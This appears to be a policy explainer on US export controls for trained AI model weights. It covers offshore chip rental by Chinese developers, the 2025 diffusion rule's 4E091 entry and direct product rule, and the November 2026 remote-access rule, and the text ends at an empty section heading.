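# Export controls on trained AI model weights as a backstop to controls on remote compute

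## What gap does chip rental leave, and what would a control on weights do about it?

An export control on model weights requires people to get a government licence before sending a trained AI model, as a file, to another country. The United States adopted one in January 2025 and formally withdrew it in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirms that the United States never enforced the rule. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US controls on civilian and dual-use technology.

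Much of the interest in controlling model weights comes from a gap in the controls on chips. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could rent those chips in a third country, train a model on them over the internet and take the weights home. Requiring a licence to export the weights might cover such cases.

### What a training run leaves behind

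A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes weights as the "mathematical parameters that encode an AI system's learned capabilities". Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them closed and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface.

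Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. Running the finished model is called inference. The chips combine a question with the weights to produce an answer, and the weights don't change.

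Training and inference need very different amounts of hardware. CSIS puts the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, at around 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations of the relevant kind per second. At a third of that rate, the cluster would need about six weeks, and more ambitious runs last for months or need more and better chips. All of those chips have to exchange results constantly, so a developer cannot easily split the run among small groups of chips in different places. For inference, one copy of a model can run on a single server or a small group of them, and the operator adds copies as users arrive. Serving a whole country still takes a great many chips, and CSIS counts inference among China's remaining bottlenecks, but the operator can build up that capacity piecemeal.

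A trained model is small enough to move easily. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer it in under five hours. A company could train a model on a rented cluster in Malaysia and have the weights in Beijing the same day.

The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, reported before the November rule that Chinese firms were training their most advanced models on US chips in offshore data centres and using domestic chips largely for lower-end inference. If so, the gap is that Chinese firms can do the training, for which China most lacks hardware, abroad and then transfer the weights as a file to China for inference, which it can manage at home.

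### When US law requires a licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to particular items that move in particular ways, and do not forbid helping China with AI in general. An exporter has to work through a sequence of questions to find out whether a transaction needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official guide to that sequence, *Part 732*, covers what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and any other conduct, such as financing, that supports a weapons project.

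Ahead of all of these comes jurisdiction. An item has to be "subject to the EAR", and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out the ways in which that can happen:

- The item is in the United States.
- It is of US origin, wherever it is now.
- It is foreign-made but contains controlled American content above a set share of its value.
- It is foreign-made but comes from specified American technology, software or equipment, under what lawyers call a foreign direct product rule.

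A direct product rule lets American law apply to an Nvidia chip made in a Taiwanese factory and bought by a Malaysian company. With a few exceptions, the export regulations do not cover information or software that has been published.

To determine whether an item subject to the regulations needs a licence, the exporter first has to classify it by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are in 3A090, and the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models had their own entry, 4E091, until November 2026. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are classed as EAR99 and need a licence only if the destination, recipient or use is restricted.

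The item also has to move. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, a reexport is one from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. Because transmissions count, an upload is treated the same way as a physical shipment. Revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is also legally an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

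Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a model in Johor and sends the weights to its parent. Sending the file from one foreign country to another is a reexport only if the file is already subject to the EAR. This file has never been in the United States, so unless it contains enough controlled American software or technology, it is subject to the EAR only under a direct product rule that treats weights as a product of the chips. The January 2025 rule had such a provision. Without one, the file's classification and destination don't matter.

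### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

When a company rents a chip abroad, the chip does not move. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company asking about cloud computing that the service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to software that customers use on a server without downloading it.

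An exception covered Americans who knew that their service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, but it has little to do with commercial AI. A supplier already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), even if the delivery address was in Malaysia. So a Chinese firm could not freely buy the chips there, but it could rent access to them from someone who had bought them. The November 2026 rule changed this for large rentals. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads it as substantially narrowing the old position without wholly overturning it.

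The company that requested the 2009 opinion also asked whether a cloud provider is the "exporter" of data that a customer's work produces. BIS answered that it generally is not, since the customer gets the main benefit of sending the data abroad. A foreign customer cannot be the exporter either, because the regulations reserve that word for a person in the United States. The question was about computing in general, long before anyone trained a large language model, and sending weights out of a data centre in Malaysia would be a reexport rather than an export. Still, trained weights are data that a customer's work produces, and the opinion gave companies that rent out training clusters no reason to ask where the weights were sent.

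### Four points of intervention

Between the chip factory and a person in Shanghai typing a question to a chatbot, a government has four chances to step in.

| Point of intervention | What passes from one party to another | Who would need the licence or do the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the chip | Hardware | The chip's seller, and anyone who resells it |
| Rental of the compute | Time on a machine that stays put | The data-centre operator and its chip supplier |
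| Movement of the weights | A file | Whoever holds the file, usually the tenant |
| Use of the model | Questions and answers | The company that runs the model |

A weight control is in the third row, after training and before use. Controls on sale and rental deny access to the cluster, so a refusal means that the model is never trained, or is weaker. By the time a weight control applies, the tenant has paid for the run and the model is finished. One successful transfer is enough to defeat the control, because sending a file leaves the original in place and the recipient can make unlimited copies. But a suitably drafted weight control would apply however the tenant got the computing power, whether under its own name, through a shell company, or in many rentals each too small to need a licence.

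A control on weights also suits existing law better than a rental control in one respect. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that remote access strains a system built for "discrete, shippable items". Weights are at least discrete, and they are sent from one place to another. The advantage of a rental control is that cloud companies are well placed to observe the activity it covers. Tang and Tran note that these companies already meter their customers' usage for billing and can in principle cut off access in real time. Nobody tracks where a file goes next in the same way.

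A control on weights would not restrict remote use of a model, because a person who queries a model never receives its weights. The House Select Committee complained that Chinese firms could also reach advanced Western models through interfaces hosted abroad, and wanted the law to treat that access like an export. A weight control would not cover that access, nor would it stop a Chinese company from leaving its own model on a server in Malaysia and answering customers in China from there.

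Who owns the weights also matters. According to CSIS, the 2025 rule was motivated by worries that someone would steal model weights and that subsidiaries would do large training runs abroad and then transfer the weights to China. An American lab that guards its best model already has commercial reasons to keep the weights from leaving, and a control mostly reinforces them. When a tenant trains its own model on rented chips, the company that must comply with the control is the one that wants to send the weights. The backstop, meaning a second control that catches what the controls on chips and rental miss, concerns only this second case, which is much harder to police.

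### The case for a backstop

Written out as an argument, the case has four premises.

1. The tenant wants the weights in China.
2. To get there, the weights must cross a border or change hands.
3. US law can reach them, even though a foreign company made them in a foreign country.
4. The authorities can detect a breach, or the prospect of a penalty can deter one.

If all four hold, a licence requirement on weights would remove much of the benefit of training abroad, even where controls on chips and rental had failed.

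Each of these premises is plausible, but none is safe to assume. A Chinese developer has good reasons to want its model at home, including Beijing's aim of controlling every layer of AI technology from the chips up, which the House Select Committee describes at length. But a developer that can serve its customers from Singapore may not be in a hurry to move it there. The premise about borders is weaker than it sounds, because a company that posts its weights publicly also delivers them to China, by a route that the regulations don't cover. Legal reach depends on a direct product rule of the kind that BIS has just withdrawn, and on other countries tolerating it. Detection is difficult because two terabytes of encrypted data look much the same whether they contain a language model or a film archive.

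The premises also have to hold together. Someone who gives each of them an 80 per cent chance, granting the ones before it, should give the whole argument about 41 per cent. The figure is only an illustration, and it is somewhat unfair to the backstop, since deterrence comes in degrees. A control that worried only the large Chinese firms with foreign business to lose might still be worth having, because few others can afford a frontier training run. The later sections test each premise in turn, against a legal background that has changed several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's alert, dates the current build-up of chip controls from October 2022. The main events are these:

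- **January 2009:** BIS advises that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR.
- **October 2022:** BIS begins its series of controls on advanced computing chips for China.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, which includes a control on certain closed weights.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule.
- **By February 2026:** The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export-control authority to cloud computing.
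- **19 November 2026:** The remote-access rule takes effect and removes most of the diffusion rule, including the classification for weights.

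## How does a model trained abroad reach China, and does it need to?

The best-documented case of a Chinese company training a model abroad and taking it home comes from Malaysia. Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four engineers flew there from Beijing in early March 2025, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers to build a model, and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

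The trip took months to plan. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected large changes to be hard once the data had left the country. They flew the data out on drives because sending that much over the internet could take months. The year before, they had packed all the drives in one suitcase. This time they split them among four so that Malaysian customs officers would be less likely to ask questions.

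They were just as careful about the tenant's name. In July 2024 the company had used the same data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to audit the end users of their chips more strictly. Late that year the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian firm instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. A landlord or chip supplier who checked only the name on the lease would have found a local firm. A control on weights is meant to catch tenants who hide behind firms like this.

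Huang and Lin, who relied on people involved in the operation and a corporate registry document, do not identify the model or say what the company did with it afterwards. The case therefore shows that the route works, but not how much China gained from it. Whether the run was large enough to fall under a weight control is a separate question.

The 60 drives held 80 terabytes in total, or about 1.3 terabytes each, but some later accounts overstate the amount. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* puts it at 4.8 petabytes (4,800 terabytes), which is what 60 drives would hold at 80 terabytes each. No hard drive on sale in 2025 had a capacity close to 80 terabytes.

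Malaysia's trade ministry responded within a week. According to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), it was checking whether anyone had broken a domestic law, but said Malaysian law does not class servers with Nvidia or other AI chips as controlled goods. The ministry offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods covered by their own export rules, and said circumventing export controls was illegal. Newswav's *Miti verifying reports of Chinese firm using Nvidia, AI chips* quotes the ministry as saying that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions" within Malaysian law. China's foreign ministry said it requires Chinese firms to obey local laws and opposes attempts to coerce other countries into restricting cooperation with China.

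The Vibes' *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* reports that the minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, later said investigators had so far found no evidence of chip smuggling. The company in this case, however, had rented its chips under a signed lease. According to AFP, the ministry's statement dealt with servers and data centres, not the model that left the country. Enforcing a US rule on weights would have required help from the Malaysian government, which had shown no sign of treating the model's export as its concern.

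### How big is the file?

The internet was too slow for sending the engineers' data, but it would have been fast enough for their model. A trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, a common precision for running large models, and two terabytes at 16 bits. A one-gigabit-per-second line can send one terabyte (8 trillion bits) in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

The largest Chinese models are now at or above that scale. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, described a general push towards it in June. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's great AI migration", 2026), an essay in the Chinese business press, puts Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, at one trillion parameters, its successor K3 at 2.8 trillion, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion.

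| What someone sends | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A 400-gigabyte model | 0.4 TB | 53 minutes |
| Kimi K2 at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro at 8 bits | 1.6 TB | 3.6 hours |
| Kimi K3 at 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours |
| A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model | about 14 TB | 31 hours |
| The training data in the Malaysian case | 80 TB | 7.4 days |

A checkpoint is a snapshot that a team saves during training so that it can restart after a fault. It contains the weights and the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter, which together take up around 14 bytes per parameter in a standard set-up. A company would need the whole checkpoint to stop a run in Malaysia and resume it exactly in China, but it would need only the weights to run the finished model or adapt it with some further training.

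The estimate that the 80 terabytes would take "months" to transfer implies a slow connection. Two months would mean an average of about 120 megabits per second, an eighth of the speed in the table. Even at that speed, a 400-gigabyte model would have reached Beijing in about seven hours, so a company that has to fly its data out can still send the weights home over the same connection.

### Later reports

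Huxiu reports that the suitcases soon went out of use, and that engineers instead logged in from Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai to clusters in Southeast Asia or northern Europe. It also says that companies across the industry did pre-training, the most compute-intensive stage, in which the model learns from most of its data, abroad. They then brought the weights home and ran the models for Chinese users on chips in China. This is the plainest published description of the whole route. Huxiu gives no source for it, but it matches what the House Select Committee on the CCP reported about offshore training and domestic inference.

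In November 2025, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), The Irish Times' reprint of the story. The companies typically leased space from non-Chinese owners, and offshore training had risen steadily since April, when Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The story does not trace any weights, but it reports that Chinese companies were increasingly using Chinese-made chips for inference. If some of those chips were running models trained in Southeast Asia, the weights had been moved to China.

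Several other reports discuss ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but say less about where its weights end up. Huxiu reports that an overseas subsidiary has rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Glomfjord, in northern Norway, since May 2025. The House Select Committee also cites a much larger project in Malaysia, with about 36,000 B200s supplied through a company called Aolani Cloud. It writes as if the deployment were under way, but the Wall Street Journal story behind that figure described a plan. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* notes that the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan went through, and that Aolani was operating about $100 million of hardware at the time. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* says ByteDance meant to use the chips for research and development outside China.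 If it did, the resulting weights may have no reason to enter China.

Moonshot planned to train K4, the successor to K3, on an Indonesian cluster from 2027 under a lease worth about $150 million. It has reportedly given up the lease, according to Huxiu, so that cluster will produce no weights to control. It is unclear where Moonshot trained K3, but the model's release in July 2026 drew attention to offshore chip rental. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next month that a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rent chips overseas. Moonshot published K3's weights, so nobody had to smuggle them across a border.

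On an earnings call in November 2026, the week the remote-access rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training timelines of Tencent's next models (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). This is indirect evidence that Tencent was counting on chips abroad for training, since it would otherwise have little reason to tell its investors this. Chan also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published in October before the rule, that overseas data centres could have supplied about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

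DeepSeek is the main exception. People familiar with the company told the Financial Times that it trains its models in China, on Nvidia chips it bought before the export bans and with a team of Huawei engineers stationed at its Hangzhou headquarters.

Together, these reports are good evidence that large Chinese developers have trained models abroad. They contain much less evidence about what happened to the weights, and the only weights anyone has traced back to China are those of the unnamed company in Malaysia.

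### What would China lose if the weights stayed abroad?

If a weight control stopped every model trained on rented chips abroad from entering China, the damage would depend on what the developer or the Chinese state wanted to do with the model.

A company that sells to customers outside China would lose almost nothing by keeping its weights abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance already use Southeast Asian data centres to serve their overseas customers, as The Irish Times reports. Moonshot has been arranging to share revenue with several American cloud companies that host K3 on their own chips, which also reduces the load on Moonshot's chips. Chips in China could run these services too, but they are in short supply and further from the users, and the profits reach the parent company wherever the weights are stored. This kind of business may grow. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work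 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Chinese labs may respond to the November rule by training at home and running inference overseas. The weights would then be leaving China, so a US control on sending them there would have no effect.

Services for users inside China are harder to run from abroad because of restrictions on data. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese tech companies may not move private data out of the country, so when a client wants a model customised on its own records, the training has to happen in China. A question that contains a patient's file or a draft contract presumably raises the same difficulty. A bank or a hospital would therefore need the weights on a server in China. Requests without private data, such as one for a recipe, might still be handled abroad. Beijing and Singapore are about 4,500 kilometres apart, and a signal in optical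 fibre could make the round trip in some 45 milliseconds, too short a delay for a chatbot user to notice. Any developer would also be uneasy about running its home business from a rented building in a country that is open to pressure from Washington.

Chips in China can run these models, but they are in short supply. ByteDance's Doubao assistant has more than 200 million daily users there, and Huxiu says that answering them takes computing power away from training. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, it told customers that a shortage of high-end chips limited the service, and that prices would fall once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume later in the year. The software is also improving. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a plug-in mechanism that Huawei contributed to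 vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have also ended up in China despite the controls.

If a Chinese developer could not bring its offshore model into China, it would offer users there the best alternative it could get, perhaps a model it had trained on domestic chips or one that another Chinese developer had published. China would lose the difference in quality between the offshore model and that alternative, which is a good deal less than the offshore model's whole value.

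The size of that difference depends on how well Chinese firms can train at home, and the evidence is mixed. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek tried in 2025 to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, ran into instability, software trouble and slow connections between chips, and repeatedly postponed the release. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the developer MiniMax, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, Chi and Xu report. However, Shen (2026) found in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that a growing number of Chinese labs were experimenting with domestic chips for earlier phases of training. This evidence suggests that the gap is real but probably shrinking.

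Military and intelligence users have the clearest need for a local copy, because people working on an isolated network can't reach a model hosted in Singapore. Hardware is the easy part. These users are few compared with the public, and a few racks could serve a whole department of analysts. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's H200, which BIS began to license for China case by case in January 2026, has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. That is just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, and three such servers would hold K3.

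A military user needs to obtain an offshore model's weights only once, and a government that wants them badly can send a courier. The military could also use a model that DeepSeek trained in China or one that another developer has published. A weight control would matter to the military only if the offshore model were much better than these and the government could not obtain it secretly. Neither Huang and Lin nor The Irish Times mentions a military user, so military use of the offshore models in those reports is possible but undocumented.

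To do further research on a model, researchers need its weights to be where their chips are. While a company rents a cluster abroad, its staff can log in from Beijing and run experiments on the model there, so a ban on taking the weights home is only an inconvenience. Once the lease ends, the ban means they lose the model unless they can move it to another cluster abroad. A weight control would therefore hurt research much more if rental were also limited. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the November rule gives data centres already serving Chinese companies above its threshold 90 days to obtain a licence, so some developers may soon have to decide where to put models they now keep abroad.

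A company would also need the weights in China to split training between countries. It could pre-train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and do everything after that in China, where it may also use its clients' private data. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason at greater length, has usually taken far less computing power than pre-training. DeepSeek post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Huxiu.

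### What comes home anyway

A weight control blocks the transfer of a model file, but not the skills people gain by training the model. A team that manages a training run by remote login never leaves China, and it learns how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and what to do when a run goes wrong. Some of that skill applies only to Nvidia's hardware. The House Select Committee notes that most Chinese firms still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that a dozen domestic chipmakers offer incompatible alternatives, so a team moving to Huawei's chips has to relearn part of the job.

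Training methods are easier to transfer than weights. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words) using its own optimiser, MuonClip, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A description of such a method, including which settings worked and which failed, would fit in an email and could be very valuable. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding the earlier experiments that settled the design. A company that has done its experiments abroad can repeat the successful run at home without paying for the failures again, if it has enough chips for that run.

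The training data was usually in China to begin with. The engineers in the Malaysian case carried copies of it, and the cleaned data sets they had spent eight weeks preparing were presumably still on the company's machines.

A model's abilities can also reach China through its outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher), and the student gains much of the teacher's ability without anyone copying the teacher's weights. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated distillation of leading American models, partly to offset the limits on chips. A Chinese company with its own model in Malaysia could do this much more easily. It would face no terms of service and no risk of losing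 its account. It could also record the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which teaches the student more than the chosen token alone. Owners of closed models rarely reveal these probabilities in full.

At about four bytes per token, 100 billion tokens of text take up 400 gigabytes, roughly as much as the engineers brought back from Malaysia. A licence requirement for weights would not apply to these files. However, the student is usually somewhat weaker than its teacher, especially on tasks the sample of answers did not cover, and training it still requires chips in China.

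### How much does this weaken the backstop?

A sceptic can argue that the control would take away the least valuable part of the operation, because the company would keep its staff, methods, data and foreign revenue, and could use the model's answers to train a substitute at home. The sceptic can add that the control is most likely to deter large firms with foreign business to lose, and that these firms can also most easily leave a model in Singapore and earn money from it there. They would comply because they would lose little by doing so, so their compliance would do little to hold China back. The military does need the file at home, but it is the user least likely to apply for a licence.

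Supporters of a control can answer that the substitutes, distilling a model and repeating a training run, both take computing power in China, and these companies went abroad because they were short of it. If a new model stays near the front of the field for only a few months, spending several of them rebuilding it at home is a serious setback. The company in the Malaysian case also went to considerable trouble to take its model home when it could have left it on the server, which suggests that it valued having the file in China.

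They can also argue that a control would preserve US leverage over Chinese companies' models. Washington can press a data centre in Malaysia to cut off a model that a Chinese company runs there, but nobody outside China can recall a file once it is in Beijing. This seems a better argument than the claim that a control would deny China the technology, because it still holds if the staff and methods return to China. It would be strongest for services to banks, hospitals and other users whose data has to stay in China, since their suppliers would have to offer a weaker domestic model or lose the sale. But it depends on Chinese companies continuing to keep their best models abroad, and the November rule gives them a reason to stop.

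## What did the 2025 AI diffusion rule do about model weights?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, included a licence requirement for model weights. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Nobody had to comply yet when the Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their hard drives in March.

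Most of the rule's 41 pages deal with chips. BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but companies from the United States and 18 listed allies could buy them almost freely. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. Every other country had a quota equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips for 2025 to 2027, with separate, larger allowances for data centres that BIS had approved in advance.

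The control on weights used the same list of 18 allies. Ten are in the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the other eight are the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The list did not include Malaysia or Singapore, where Chinese companies were renting chips.

BIS argued that the weights are the part of a model most worth guarding. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, but producing new weights still takes thousands of advanced chips. Someone who obtains the weights, which may take only a single leak, can also more easily remove the model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse help with weapons.

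### Who needed a licence

BIS created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. It defined parameters as any value a model learns in training. The entry did not cover published weights, or the weights of closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model.

The letter E in the code classifies weights as technology, a category that mostly covers technical know-how. BIS could have classified them as software, since it describes AI models as software programs elsewhere in the rule. The choice mattered because the deemed-export rules apply to technology and source code, so letting a foreign engineer inspect the weights could require a licence even if the file stayed where it was.

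Section 742.6(a)(13) of the regulations required a licence to export, reexport or transfer these weights to any destination. In principle, this included a Californian lab sending its own model to London.

BIS described its policy on licence applications in three different ways in the same document. One passage of the preamble, which explains the legal text, announced a presumption of denial for every application. A second passage kept that presumption for destinations outside the list of allies but promised a presumption of approval for those on it. The binding legal text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI policy documents, goes by headquarters instead of destination. BIS would presume denial for any end user if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies. A Chinese company's office in London could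 therefore expect approval under the second passage of the preamble but denial under the legal text.

A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), would have let companies make most transfers among allies without applying to BIS, if they met set conditions. For weights, the recipient or its ultimate parent had to have its headquarters in the United States or a listed ally, and the recipient had to be located outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The recipient also had to keep the weights in a facility that met specified security standards. An American lab could therefore have put its best model in a secure data centre that an American company ran in Brazil. Chip buyers had to sign a certificate to use the exception, and BIS wanted a copy for large purchases. BIS asked for no such certificate for weights, so it would often not have known where the controlled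 models were.

Treating weights as technology would have caused trouble inside the labs, which employ researchers from all over the world, so BIS exempted disclosures to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American lab could work on its weights without a licence. The exemption did not cover visiting researchers. It also excluded the foreign staff of a Chinese company's American subsidiary, because their ultimate employer is in China.

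### How a chip in Malaysia put the weights under US law

A model trained in the United States is automatically subject to the Export Administration Regulations. For models trained elsewhere, BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l).

Under direct product rules for chips, a foreign factory's output could already be subject to US regulations if certain American technology produced the factory (a "plant" in the regulations) or one of its important machines (a "major component"). BIS applied this idea to AI training by treating the chips and servers in a data centre as major components of a plant, and the weights as the plant's product.

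Weights made abroad came under the rule if they met these conditions:

- The file fitted the definition in ECCN 4E091.
- A plant, or a major component of one, outside the United States had produced it.
- That plant or component was itself subject to US regulations, and was on the control list as an advanced AI chip or as equipment containing one.

There was also a condition about destination, but any place in the world satisfied it.

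A chip from a Taiwanese factory is subject to US regulations if it was made using American technology, and model weights are then subject to them if they were produced using that chip. BIS had to address both steps. Until January 2025, the product rule for advanced chips applied mainly to chips going to certain groups of countries, none of which included Malaysia. A chip made in Taiwan and sold to a Malaysian firm might therefore have been outside US law, along with anything produced using it. The diffusion rule extended the chip rule to every destination.

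US jurisdiction depended on the chips used to train a model, regardless of who developed it. A large closed model that a French lab trained in Paris on Nvidia chips would have been subject to American regulations, while one that a Chinese lab trained on chips designed and made without American technology would not. The developer's nationality affected only whether it qualified for the exception and how BIS would treat an application.

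BIS did not specify how much of a training run had to take place on controlled chips for the product rule to apply. Its conditions for approved data centres restricted training a model "in whole or in part", but the product rule had no such wording. A developer that used Nvidia chips for only the last 10 per cent of a run might have been able to argue that those chips had not produced the weights, though one that used them for 90 per cent could hardly have done so.

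A developer could also try to claim that modifying the controlled file had made it a different one. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further, usually on examples of a particular task, and changes many of its weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file and changes almost every number in it. BIS ruled out this claim in a note to the product rule, under which a foreign-made item in 4E091 includes versions further trained or modified by these or other techniques. It explained in the preamble that the chips used for the extra work make no difference. A controlled model trained on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would therefore stay controlled even if the company then quantized it on a Huawei server.

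The note deals with later versions of the same model. It fits distillation less well, because the student model need not contain any of the teacher's weights. BIS tried to cover some cases of distillation through how it counted training operations.

### What BIS asked of the companies that rent out chips

BIS attached conditions to chip sales and advised companies that rent out computing power, but it did not reclassify such rentals as exports.

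BIS gave this advice as a red flag, one of a list of circumstances that should make a company look harder at a transaction. Ignoring a red flag is not itself an offence, but it makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know. Red flag 28 covered a provider helping to train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were outside the United States and the listed allies. BIS warned of a "substantial risk" that someone would send the weights abroad without a licence, and that the provider would then have aided and abetted the violation. It advised providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

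After the 2009 opinion on cloud computing, a provider had little reason to ask where a customer's data went. The red flag gave it a reason to ask, but the advice was quite easy to follow. If the tenant replied that it would keep the model in Malaysia, and nothing suggested otherwise, the provider had done what BIS asked.

It is also unclear how broadly BIS meant the warning to apply. In the preamble, it discussed cloud companies located in the United States and customers that were American subsidiaries of foreign firms. The wording of the red flag has no such limit and would cover a Malaysian cloud company with a customer from Shanghai, though a Malaysian company with no American business might have ignored it.

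The conditions on chip sales were stricter. Data centres that BIS had approved in advance, known as validated end users, could import chips without applying for a licence each time. In return, neither they nor the rest of their corporate group could train a 4E091 model outside the United States and the 18 allies without BIS's permission. They also could not rent chips to a company from outside those countries to train such a model. They could store controlled weights only in those countries, or in secure facilities elsewhere that companies from those countries owned or ran. Facilities in Macau or an arms-embargoed country did not qualify. A data centre that broke these terms risked losing its approval and its supply of chips.

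An approved data centre could still rent out chips for inference, fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training, and let customers query a model through a programming interface.

Companies in allied countries that bought chips under the AIA exception had to make a similar promise about rental. A German cloud company, for example, had to certify that it would not rent those chips to a Chinese or Malaysian developer for training a 4E091 model unless BIS agreed. Small buyers did not have to make this promise, because the certificate for their purchases does not mention rental. BIS let a company import the equivalent of about 1,700 H200 chips a year without a licence if neither it nor any parent company was based in an arms-embargoed country. But 1,700 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need more than nine years to perform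 2 × 10^26 operations.

The weight control was therefore only one of BIS's measures for dealing with offshore training. A large data centre that had bought its chips under the new system would already have promised not to host the training run. The weight control would have mattered if the data centre's operator broke that promise, failed to recognise who its customer was, or had bought its chips before the conditions existed.

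### An example: from Malaysia to Shanghai

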